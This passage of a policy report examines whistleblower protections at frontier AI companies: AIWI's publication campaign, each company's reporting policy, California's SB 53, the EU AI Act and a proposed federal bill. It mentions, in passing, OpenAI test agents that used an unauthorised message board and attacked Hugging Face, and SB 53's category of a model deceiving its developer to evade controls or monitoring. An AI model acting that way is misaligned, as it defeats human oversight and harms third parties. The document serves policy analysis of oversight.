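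The investigator may not understand the technology, so Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to employers, recommends putting AI experts on the investigation team. It also recommends taking even vague or inflammatory complaints seriously, and suggests hiring outside lawyers, partly for independence and partly to strengthen the company's claim that the investigation is legally privileged. Privilege could keep the findings from an employee who later sues for retaliation, and AIWI complains that OpenAI has not promised not to use it this way.

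The company may also stop communicating with an employee who reported a problem, and Debevoise warns that frustrated employees then take their complaints elsewhere. Some silence is legitimate because colleagues have a right to privacy about discipline, but it means the employee cannot tell whether anyone dealt with the problem.

Anonymity is the hardest part to guarantee. OpenAI says it cannot see the metadata of reports sent through the Integrity Line, and it can exchange messages there without learning who the sender is. But software cannot hide what a report is about, and the subject can narrow down who sent it. If only a handful of people had seen the message board in May, an anonymous report about it would have made all of them suspects.

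AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites a figure that 95 per cent of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. The figure is high partly because many people report internally first, and partly because an employer can't punish someone for a confidential report to a regulator if it never learns of the report. Still, the figure supports AIWI's advice to see an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern internally.

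### What the campaign asks for

AIWI launched the campaign on 30 July 2025 at a National Whistleblower Day event on Capitol Hill. It has more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees, legal experts and academics. WIN (2025), an international network of whistleblowing organisations, and several of its members joined the campaign. The campaign addresses OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral.

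AIWI grades companies by how much they disclose, whatever the quality of their policies.

- **Level 0** means that a company says it has a policy, forbids retaliation in general terms and gives a contact address.
- **Level 1** means that it publishes the policy itself. Readers should be able to see whom it protects, what they can report, who investigates and how long that takes, and when employees may go to outsiders.
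- **Level 2** means that it publishes evidence of how the system works. AIWI's examples include the number of reports and their outcomes, complaints of retaliation, the share of reporters who later left the company, and surveys of whether staff trust the channel.

AIWI wants every company to reach at least Level 1. This demand is easier to check than most made of AI companies, because AIWI names the companies and the document, and publishing the document is itself proof of compliance. There is no deadline, but that matters less than usual because outsiders can check at any time who has published. The demand is also easy to meet, since a description of who handles complaints contains no trade secrets. Level 2 is a little harder to check because AIWI gives examples of statistics without requiring a fixed set, so a company could publish only the flattering ones.

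Partial publication causes some confusion. In December 2025 AIWI called Anthropic the second major AI company to publish its policy, yet in June 2026 AIWI's campaign table still marked Anthropic "No" at Level 1. AIWI may not have updated the table, or it may have decided that a policy on one subject isn't enough. It should explain the reason, since its campaign relies on a simple yes or no.

Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, told Transformer that one company had sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. He would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it privately.

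The campaign's influence is hard to measure. OpenAI first published a policy in October 2024, after the scandal over its exit agreements but before the campaign began. Anthropic published its policy five months after the campaign launched, with no scandal or regulator forcing it to, so the campaign may well have helped.

### What each company has published

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked them about their whistleblowing policies in 2025. The table uses OpenAI's published policy, Anthropic's website and AIWI's description of Anthropic's policy. For Google DeepMind and xAI, it uses the companies' answers printed in the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), which outsiders can't check against the full text of a policy.

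| Company | What the public can read | What staff can report | Former staff and contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A full policy | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Contractors covered; former staff only where EU law requires it |
| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Suspected breaches of that policy | Anthropic says it protects both, but wrote the published policy for employees and board members |
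| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct, but not its internal policies | By its own account, illegal conduct, breaches of its safety framework and wider safety concerns | By its own account, both covered, with fewer channels |
| Meta | No full policy | No specific provision for AI safety found in 2025 | Narrow coverage, according to the institute |
| xAI | No policy | By its own account, illegal conduct only | Narrow coverage, according to the institute |

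#### OpenAI

OpenAI's policy covers employees, interns and anyone else who provides services to the company, though OpenAI asks contractors to report to their own employer first if the matter is not an emergency and involves no OpenAI staff. Everyone covered may report to a government authority without telling OpenAI. The policy doesn't protect someone who goes to the press, except in limited circumstances under EU law.

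In the 2025 survey, a question about disclosure to outsiders gave journalists as an example, and OpenAI chose the answer that it broadly protected such disclosure. It added a note that its policy specifically protected reports to government agencies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) nevertheless gave OpenAI ten out of ten for protecting disclosure to the media. The policy's text matters because anyone who reads the current version can see that an employee in California should not rely on that score.

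The policy also lists "using non-approved communication channels" as misconduct but does not name the approved ones. This became important when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the January text significantly or partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations on the previous version. OpenAI told AIWI that it had already begun the revision, so the changes can't all be attributed to AIWI. The policy still offers no appeal to an employee who disagrees with the outcome, and AIWI doubts that employees could enforce the policy's promises in court beyond what the law already guarantees.

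#### Anthropic

Anthropic's published policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The company handles other misconduct under policies that it had not published when AIWI reviewed the document in December 2025. Reports went to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, or to its president if they concerned that officer. The president, Daniela Amodei, is the chief executive's sister, so an employee with a complaint about him might not have trusted this arrangement. Anthropic updated the policy in March 2026 to add reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

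When a whistleblowing channel covers breaches of a company's own commitments, dropping a commitment narrows what employees can report. Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow down or stop, so an employee who thinks it should stop can no longer report its failure to do so as a breach.

On its transparency page, last updated in July 2026, Anthropic describes the anonymous channel as being for breaches of the scaling policy, but lists cyberattacks under a separate compliance framework. Someone worried about a model's hacking skills might therefore not know whether to use the channel. Staff also have an emergency response system and a general forum for safety concerns, but Anthropic does not describe either as anonymous.

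#### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google told the Future of Life Institute that it acknowledges reports within seven days and gives a final outcome within 90, and that people who report can go to regulators if it misses these deadlines. OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports sooner but sets no deadline for a final outcome. But the institute's graders gave Google no points for prompt acknowledgement and only two out of ten for timely feedback. Publishing Google's internal policies would show whether they contain these commitments. The institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) had asked Google DeepMind to do so in July 2025. A year later, AIWI's table still showed no full policy from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

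Meta is not among the companies whose survey answers the institute printed. The graders gave Meta eight out of ten for making its policy accessible, but zero for every provision specific to AI safety. AIWI does not count Meta as having published a policy, so the two groups seem to disagree about what counts as publication. Neither found anything written for engineers who want to report a worrying test result.

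xAI said that it had a policy and kept it private. By its own answers, it allows anonymous reports without specifying any technical protection for the sender, sets no timelines and protects outside disclosure only to a regulator. An xAI employee who feared a catastrophe but could not point to a broken law would apparently have no right to use the channel.

### Whether employees know and trust the channels

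AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier companies, and reports that a large share did not know about or understand their company's whistleblowing system. In its anonymous survey, one person felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected that using them would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider said that managers automatically learned when someone took training on internal whistleblowing.

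This is useful as a list of fears, but it can't show how common they are. AIWI's campaign page gives no sample size, response rate or breakdown by company, and people who answer a whistleblower group's questions are probably more worried than their colleagues. A company could get much better evidence by surveying all its staff anonymously and publishing the results, as AIWI suggests for Level 2.

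Better data exist outside AI. AIWI cites a 2020 study from George Washington University that analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American firms. Firms with more internal reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. The study doesn't prove that the reports prevented the fines, because a firm whose managers listen may both attract more reports and break fewer laws. But it suggests that a company with hardly any reports should worry. The study is less informative about dangerous conduct that is legal, since such conduct rarely leads to a fine.

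AIWI also cites a survey of more than 1,200 companies by EQS, which sells whistleblowing software. A third of the companies that had lost money through misconduct said their reporting channels had uncovered over 80 per cent of the damage. This is weaker evidence, because the companies estimated their own losses and could count only the misconduct they had found.

### Help from outside the company

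An employee who doesn't trust the internal channel can get help elsewhere. AIWI connects insiders with lawyers who work for free, helps them apply for grants towards their defence and publishes advice on digital privacy. Through its Third Opinion service, an employee can anonymously ask independent experts a question, and the employee and AIWI choose the experts together. Psst.org, another non-profit, runs a secure platform for technology workers to share concerns.

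Third Opinion could be very useful to someone who has seen an odd test result and doesn't know whether it matters. An expert might explain that the result is harmless, preventing a false alarm, or that it is serious enough to justify the risk of reporting. But employees must ask without revealing confidential information, which may make their questions too vague to answer. In May, someone at OpenAI could have asked whether test agents should be able to message one another. To learn how dangerous this particular message board was, they would probably have had to describe the server. A lawyer is a better person to tell, because the federal immunity for trade secrets can cover that conversation.

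None of these groups can give an employee legal protection that the law doesn't provide, prevent a dismissal or make a company fix a model. In *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, Scorah and Petras (2026), who co-founded Psst.org, acknowledge that recent disclosures have not meaningfully slowed AI development, because few laws back them up. They want secure networks that connect insiders with state attorneys general, journalists and public-interest lawyers. That might make disclosures more effective, but each extra person who knows about a disclosure could also expose its source.

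### When a good policy makes no difference

The obvious objection to the campaign is that a company can publish an excellent policy and ignore it. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) calls stated commitments an unreliable guide to what Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI do. OpenAI had the most complete published policy of any frontier company throughout the months before its agents attacked Hugging Face, but its staff's early sightings of the message board did not reach the people who led the response in July.

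AIWI accepts the objection, describing publication as necessary but not sufficient, and lists ways practice can fall short, such as informal retaliation and under-resourced investigations. It replies that outsiders can at least criticise a published policy and hold the company to it, and that Level 2 would show how the system performs. None of the six companies had reached Level 2 in AIWI's table.

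OpenAI, for example, could publish how many AI safety concerns reached Compliance between January and July 2026, how many of those went on to the Safety Advisory Group, and how long each step took. If none had reached Compliance, the staff who saw the warning signs either had not thought of using the channel or had not trusted it. If several had reached Compliance and stopped there, the fault would lie with the people who reviewed them.

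Whistleblowing statistics can be hard to interpret, because a rise in reports could reflect either more misconduct or more trust in the reporting channel. In a small company, even a single entry might identify someone. Companies also compile the statistics themselves, so an outside auditor would have to check them. Still, some firms in other industries publish them. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 companies in the Netherlands, 54 per cent of which published figures on their whistleblowing cases. Among AI companies, Anthropic is the closest to doing so. It has committed to internal and external reviews of whether it follows its reporting policy, and has given METR some information about how staff used the channel. It could publish similar figures every year.

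## The laws in force in California and the European Union

The law protects some whistleblowers at AI companies regardless of company policy, which a company can change at any time. Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has prohibited AI developers from punishing certain employees who warn of a catastrophe. The European Union extended its general whistleblower rules to AI on 2 August 2026. Both laws mainly protect people who go to officials or managers, and neither would clearly protect the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October.

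### Whom SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The ban on retaliation applies to all frontier developers, but only large ones must publish a safety framework and run an anonymous reporting channel.

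In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI as the only large one. That list is probably out of date, but companies seldom publish how much computing power they use, so outsiders have to guess which ones qualify. The Legislature seems to have anticipated this problem, as it told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to consider whether outsiders can verify that a company meets them.

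SB 53 gives its strongest protection to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The whistleblower chapter lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves), or alters or steals them, and this causes death, injury or property damage.
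- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, actually causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

This could cover a large share of a company's staff or very few, depending on how a court reads it. The Institute for Law & AI points out that everyone in information security helps protect the weights, so a court that reads it broadly might include all of them, while one that reads it narrowly might include only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. The institute thinks most people whose work relates to AI safety probably qualify. An engineer on a product team who comes across a dangerous test result probably doesn't, and would have to rely on California's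 general whistleblower law.

That law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of the law. Neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 covers contractors, although a contractor who works full-time for a single company might persuade a court that they should count as an employee. Outside evaluators, such as the METR staff with desks at Anthropic, get no protection if the developer retaliates against them.

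### What employees can report

A covered employee can report that the developer is creating a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety, if the danger comes from a catastrophic risk. The danger doesn't have to involve a breach of the law, which is the main advance on section 1102.5. But the definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage, not counting any fall in the company's share price.

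The harm must also come about in one of three ways. The model could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. It could also escape the control of its developer or user. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a cyberattack directed by a human falls outside the definition however much damage it does.

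In Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical, a company's new model could, with a little manipulation, be made to cripple critical infrastructure. If the danger is that criminals will direct the model to do this, an employee who reports it might have no protection on this ground, even though thousands of lives could be at risk.

The employee might do better by reporting that the company broke SB 53 itself, which creates several new duties. Large developers must publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. Frontier developers have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.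 The company Bullock and Arnold describe misstated its test results in public, so an employee could report that, particularly if the false statement concerned how it had followed its framework.

Any employee, not only a covered employee, can report these breaches under section 1102.5. The Institute for Law & AI considers this the law's major success because employees can now safely correct their company's public statements about its safety framework, though only by reporting to the authorities. A company can still withdraw a promise from its framework at any time, but a large developer must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

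OpenAI's staff would have faced the same difficulty in May 2026, when they saw test agents using an unauthorised message board. Nobody had been hurt, and staff would have struggled to argue from a message board that 50 people might die. Their best chance of protection would have been the framework, which must describe how the company manages risks from models it uses internally, including models that get around oversight. If OpenAI had promised to monitor its test agents closely and wasn't doing so, any employee could have reported the breach. If the framework was vague on that point, probably only a covered employee with a strong argument about catastrophe would have been protected.

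### Whom they can tell

SB 53 protects covered employees who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. They can also use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, complains that the law doesn't specify whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. This hardly matters, because the federal attorney general is surely a federal authority. She also doubts whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, which is a more serious problem because several lawmakers have been asking OpenAI's staff and managers what happened.

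SB 53's list of recipients leaves out reporters, the public and independent evaluators, and the law makes no exception for an emergency. Covered employees' reports to officials are exempt from California's public records law, though the attorney general can pass them to the Legislature, the governor, or federal and state agencies. An employee who reported only as SB 53 provides would therefore not have given Taylor Lorenz and the other critics the proof they wanted.

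It is also unclear what an official could do with a report. If the company has broken the law, the attorney general can sue. If it is doing something dangerous but legal, the Institute for Law & AI finds no clear mandate for the attorney general to intervene, and the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make the company change what it is doing. Protecting people who report lawful dangers is still worthwhile, because a warning might prompt an investigation that uncovers a violation of the law. But an employee who risks a career to report a lawful danger should know that officials may be unable to stop it.

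### The anonymous channel

Large developers must provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can anonymously report catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

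These requirements go beyond what some companies had offered. OpenAI's published policy sets no deadline for dealing with safety concerns, so the monthly update is a gain for employees with grave ones. xAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that its channel was for illegal conduct only. A large developer must now also accept reports of catastrophic dangers that break no law. The quarterly report to directors also makes it harder for a manager to hide a complaint. If that requirement had applied to the early sightings of the message board, OpenAI's directors should have heard about them, though possibly not before the attack.

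The Institute for Law & AI found that SB 53 lets employees use the company's anonymous reporting channel if they act in good faith, but protects them against retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" in the danger. Someone who sincerely reports a weakly supported fear can therefore use the channel properly and still lose their job if the company works out who they are. SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify them. It also doesn't define what makes a channel "reasonable", so the company could put its own lawyers in charge of it.

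Outsiders can't easily check any of this, because the law doesn't require companies to publish a description of the channel or figures on its use. Staff can check part of it, since a frontier developer must tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice at work or by sending them a notice each year and having them acknowledge it.

### The burden of proof and the remedies

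SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. The employee has to show that a protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment, though not necessarily the main one. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons.

An employee can also ask for a temporary court order, for example to get their job back while the case continues. The judge needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and must consider whether refusing the order would frighten other employees. The order stays in force during any appeal. If the employee wins, the judge can make the company pay the employee's legal fees.

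Lawyers differ on what money employees can recover under SB 53. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), employees can pursue damages for any harm they suffer. Luskin objects that the law doesn't specify back pay, compensation or punitive damages and will cause more litigation about them. Greenberg Traurig is probably right, because SB 53 leaves all other remedies under state law available, but an employee may have to pay a lawyer to establish that.

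The fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is at most $10,000, or 0.002 per cent of the revenue that makes a developer "large". By comparison, a large developer that fails to publish a required document can face a penalty of up to $1 million. Any real deterrent to retaliation has to come from private lawsuits, but Luskin notes that SB 53 still permits arbitration agreements. A company could therefore settle a dispute before a private arbitrator, and the public might never learn what the evidence was.

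### How the Legislature narrowed the law

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as employees. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the final votes, replaced dozens of lines, according to the San Francisco Public Press. *Senate Third Reading, SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), the Assembly's summary, lists the removal of contractors among the changes. The amendments also restricted several kinds of safety incident to those that cause actual harm, reduced the $10 million maximum penalty and dropped a plan for independent audits from 2030. Companies no longer had to publish their risk assessments of internal models and could send confidential summaries to the state instead.

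Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, said he could not recall the details of the late changes, and his office would not name the people involved. Anthropic had given "technical assistance" and publicly supported the bill. Wiener's staff confirmed that he had met TechNet, a trade group for technology companies. None of this shows who asked for which amendment.

Removing protection for contractors is the most damaging change, because AI companies often use more contractors than employees and hire some of them to look for dangerous behaviour in models. A few months earlier, an expert panel convened by the governor had recommended protecting contractors and other third parties. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, called the narrower definition "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a transparency group, objected that employees would need "a crystal ball"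 to prove that a risk would cause enough damage.

The law's list of safety incidents mainly determines who counts as a covered employee. Those employees can report a catastrophic danger before anyone is hurt, and every employee can report a breach of the law. The San Francisco Public Press therefore overstated the law's limits when it reported that employees are protected only if harm has already happened or they predict a mass-casualty disaster. Wiener was largely right when he told the newspaper that protection applied "before or after" the harm. Rosenberg also overstates the standard, since employees need reasonable cause for their belief but don't have to prove that the disaster would happen. But she is right that it is strange to ask an engineer who has just found a fault to estimate a death toll.

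Supporters of a narrow law worry about false or self-serving claims. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that more people would use wider protection unfairly. He also took seriously companies' fears about trade secrets and being "dragged in public". Business groups including TechNet told legislators that researchers often disagree about what is risky, and that companies need a clear line between protected and unprotected reports. They thought existing law provided one, because its protection depends on whether the reported conduct is illegal.

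The fear of leaking secrets is a good reason to limit who can receive a report, but a poor one for excluding contractors. A contractor who sends a test result to the attorney general hasn't given it to a competitor or a newspaper. Protecting contractors might produce more weak complaints, but it wouldn't let anyone publish a model's design. The business groups' argument for a clear line is stronger, but the death threshold doesn't provide one, because an engineer can recognise a broken rule much more easily than a danger to more than 50 people.

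Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, published before the law passed, objected that the bill would act as a "layoff shield", because an employee who expected to lose their job could file a weak complaint and obtain an order blocking the dismissal for months. It also predicted that quarterly reports to directors would give lawyers records to use in unrelated lawsuits, so companies might write the reports to protect themselves rather than to fix problems.

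The second worry seems more realistic, since a director who receives a written warning can't later claim ignorance. The law already limits the first, because a temporary order can't stop a company from dismissing someone for unrelated conduct. California also offers similar orders to employees who report ordinary violations, so if such orders made dismissals impossible, companies throughout the state would already have that problem.

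### What enforcement is known

No retaliation lawsuit or penalty under SB 53's whistleblower provisions appears to have become public by late 2026. The largest case against a frontier developer, California's suit against OpenAI on 16 November, concerns the company's testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance. Unfair competition law also covers practices that break other statutes, so SB 53 might become relevant to the case. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation under the unfair competition law, well below SB 53's maximum of $1 million.

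One possible reason is that the attack on Hugging Face doesn't fit SB 53 well, since there were no reported deaths and damage of a billion dollars seems unlikely. Four campaign groups also used unfair competition law when they sued five AI companies in November, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They couldn't have sought SB 53's civil penalties, because only the attorney general can.

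The California case could still give employees a reason to come forward. Attorney General Rob Bonta had been investigating the attack since September, and he asked anyone with information about it or similar incidents to contact his office, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He repeated the request when he sued. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that his office complained OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with him, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An employee who knew the answers and had reasonable cause to think OpenAI had broken the law could send them to Bonta with legal protection, but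 a contractor would not have that protection.

Employees may have used SB 53 even though no cases are known, because their reports are confidential and some disputes may have gone to arbitration or ended in a settlement. From 1 January 2027 the attorney general must publish a yearly summary, without names, of the reports he has reviewed. Even a count of the reports would be the first public evidence of whether employees use this route.

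### Whether SB 53 would protect the three dismissed researchers

OpenAI and the three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, disagree about the facts of the dismissals, and no court has ruled on them. The best one can do is assume the researchers' account is true and see how much of it SB 53 would cover.

OpenAI meets the requirement for the employer because it is a large frontier developer. The researchers' employment contracts would also need to be governed by California law, which is likely because OpenAI is based in San Francisco, but not certain.

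Their roles probably qualify too. All three worked on safety, and OpenAI had assigned Korbak and Balesni to help investigate the Hugging Face attack, which its own models carried out. OpenAI could argue that research is different from being "responsible" for managing incidents, but that argument would be awkward to make about Korbak and Balesni.

It is less certain that the law covers the content of their warnings. In a post reprinted by The Indian Express, Korbak says he had warned for months that OpenAI was "losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think". A model that people can't monitor might escape control, which is one of the ways a catastrophe can come about under SB 53. But the employee has to report a specific danger. A warning that a whole class of models is becoming opaque may be too general, whereas a warning that a particular model had hidden an attempt to disable its controls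 would be much more likely to qualify.

A breach of SB 53 would be easier to argue. If OpenAI had promised in its framework to keep its models monitorable, or had misled the public about how well it could monitor them, the researchers could have reported that. In their published letter, they ask OpenAI to preserve monitorability but don't accuse it of breaking the law. Wang would also need to identify a warning of her own. Her report that she had opened a sensitive email by mistake concerned her own conduct, not a danger to the public.

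SB 53's limits on who can receive a protected disclosure cause the most trouble. Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI objected to their contacts with METR and other outside safety groups. METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI's management, so SB 53 doesn't protect what they told it. This gap is odd because the same law encourages outside evaluation by requiring large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

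Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code protects an employee who reports a legal violation, even if making the report is part of the employee's duties, as the text quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) shows. But the report must still go to a government agency or to a suitable person inside the company, so Korbak's remark that "talking to METR was my job" doesn't establish that the section protects those conversations.

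SB 53 is more likely to protect the researchers' internal warnings than their outside disclosures. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they say they coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Balesni also says he discussed his proposal on monitorability with a board member and an executive. If that executive had authority over him, SB 53 might protect what Balesni told them, because they would be a permitted recipient. It wouldn't protect his sending a similar document to an outside researcher.

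To prove causation, the researchers would have to show that those internal warnings contributed to their dismissals. They might succeed even if OpenAI's leak investigation was sincere. If investigators suspected them partly because they had opposed the new model designs, a court could find that their opposition was a contributing factor. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. It could hardly provide that without telling at least the judge or arbitrator what its "significant breach of trust" was.

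But what OpenAI allegedly said in the exit meetings would help its defence. If it can prove that it dismissed Korbak only for unauthorised messages to METR, it can argue that the dismissal was unrelated to any report that SB 53 protects. Korbak therefore has to persuade the court that OpenAI actually dismissed him for his internal warnings, as he believes and OpenAI denies.

By their own account, Korbak and Balesni have a plausible but uncertain claim based on what they told their managers, and a poor one based on what they told METR. Wang's claim is weaker on the facts she has made public. All three might have other claims. Luskin notes that California courts also recognise lawsuits for dismissals that violate public policy, which don't depend on SB 53's definitions. The researchers would have been much safer if they had taken the same concerns to Bonta, who was already investigating OpenAI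 in September, but they would still have had to show that they reported a breach or a sufficiently grave danger.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, and many other systems. Article 87 of the act applies the Whistleblower Directive, a 2019 law, to people who report violations. The Directive covers a much wider group than SB 53. Contractors, suppliers' staff, volunteers, shareholders and former workers can all qualify, and so can relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe their information was true when they reported it. EU countries apply the Directive through their own laws, so remedies vary by country.

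European employees' reports must concern a breach, not just a danger, but the AI Act gives them more breaches to report. Its safety requirements normally begin at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and developers must assess and reduce serious risks even if they have not found that 50 people might die. Signatories to the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the act, must also report some incidents much sooner. According to Kodama and Chen, they have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, while California usually allows 15 days for incidents that meet its narrower definition.

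On 2 August 2026, the Directive's protection against retaliation began to apply to reports about the AI Act, and the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The office can now demand documents, get access to models, order a company to reduce a risk and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Employees can therefore report a breach to a body that has the power to examine the model.

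The AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025, before the protection began. The Office promises to acknowledge a report within seven working days and to say within 14 whether it can handle the case, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The sender should hear about any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. People can write in any official EU language, attach material in any format and answer further questions while staying anonymous, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. The AI Office has a separate complaint tool for people who don't work with an AI provider.

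Anyone who learns of a violation through their work can use the whistleblower tool, but AIWI warns that the protection against retaliation covers only people whose contracts come under EU law. That excludes most staff at the leading American companies and, since Britain has left the EU, Google DeepMind's staff in London. An engineer in San Francisco could send evidence to the AI Office and rely on its promise of confidentiality. If the company found out, California's general law might not help, because it protects reports that an employer has broken federal, state or local law.

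The Code of Practice partly fills this gap. Its signatories promise not to retaliate against anyone who, on reasonable grounds, gives authorities information from their work about serious risks from the company's models. The wording Kodama and Chen quote has no geographical limit and doesn't require a breach of law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the relevant chapter, and Meta has not. An American employee probably couldn't sue based on this promise, but could tell the AI Office that the company had broken it.

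### When Europeans can go public

The Directive also protects some disclosures to the press or the public, which SB 53 does not. Under Article 15, employees can go public if they reported to an authority, whether or not they reported internally first, and nobody took appropriate action in time. An authority normally has three months, or six in justified cases. Employees can also go public at once if they have reasonable grounds to think the breach poses an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. The same applies if reporting to the authority would probably lead to retaliation or achieve little, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

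These conditions are close to what the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter called for, which was protection for people who disclose publicly after other routes have failed. The time limit also helps to show when a route has failed, a question the letter left open. But three months is a long time in AI. Someone who had reported OpenAI's message board to the AI Office in late May would normally have had to wait until late August to disclose publicly, more than a month after the attack on Hugging Face. To do so sooner, they would have needed to show an urgent danger or a good reason to distrust the official route.

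The three researchers would have an easier case in some respects under the Directive, if EU law governed their contracts. Their exact roles wouldn't matter, and they were dismissed after protection began in August. Once they showed that they had made a protected report and lost their jobs, the law would presume retaliation, and OpenAI would have to prove a justified reason for the dismissals. They would still have to show that they had reported a breach of the AI Act and not just a worrying trend. Their messages to METR would remain a problem, because METR isn't a public authority and a private message isn't a public disclosure. Their reports to OpenAI's managers would again be the most promising part of their case.

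### New York and Illinois

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. The state will rely on its existing employment law to protect whistleblowers, according to the San Francisco Public Press. That law protects people who reasonably believe that an employer's activity poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The Institute for Law & AI notes that it covers contractors, and dangers to even one person, so it may serve AI workers better than the provisions California wrote specially for them. Illinois's general whistleblower statute already protects good-faith reports of substantial and specific dangers, so employees there don't have to depend on SB 315, the state's frontier AI law.

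## The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Legal protection for AI engineers who report dangers currently depends on the state where they work. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before the US Congress, would give workers in every state a federal right to report serious AI dangers, including those that break no law. The bill has sponsors from both parties and little open opposition, but it had not become law by the start of December 2026.

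### The bill's progress in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who had questioned OpenAI about its exit agreements, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. His office said in *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that AI companies' severance and non-disclosure agreements discouraged people from taking concerns to the federal government. BillTrack50 now also lists a fourth Democrat, Elissa Slotkin, as a sponsor. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill in the House. Bullock and Arnold note that Obernolte was also the driving force behind a plan to override state AI laws, so the bill's support extends beyond people who favour strict regulation.

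The bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee and stayed there. According to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Chuck Grassley's office, 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support of the bill. But *S. 1792*, Legisletter's bill tracker page, lists only one of the committee's 23 members as a co-sponsor as of June 2026.

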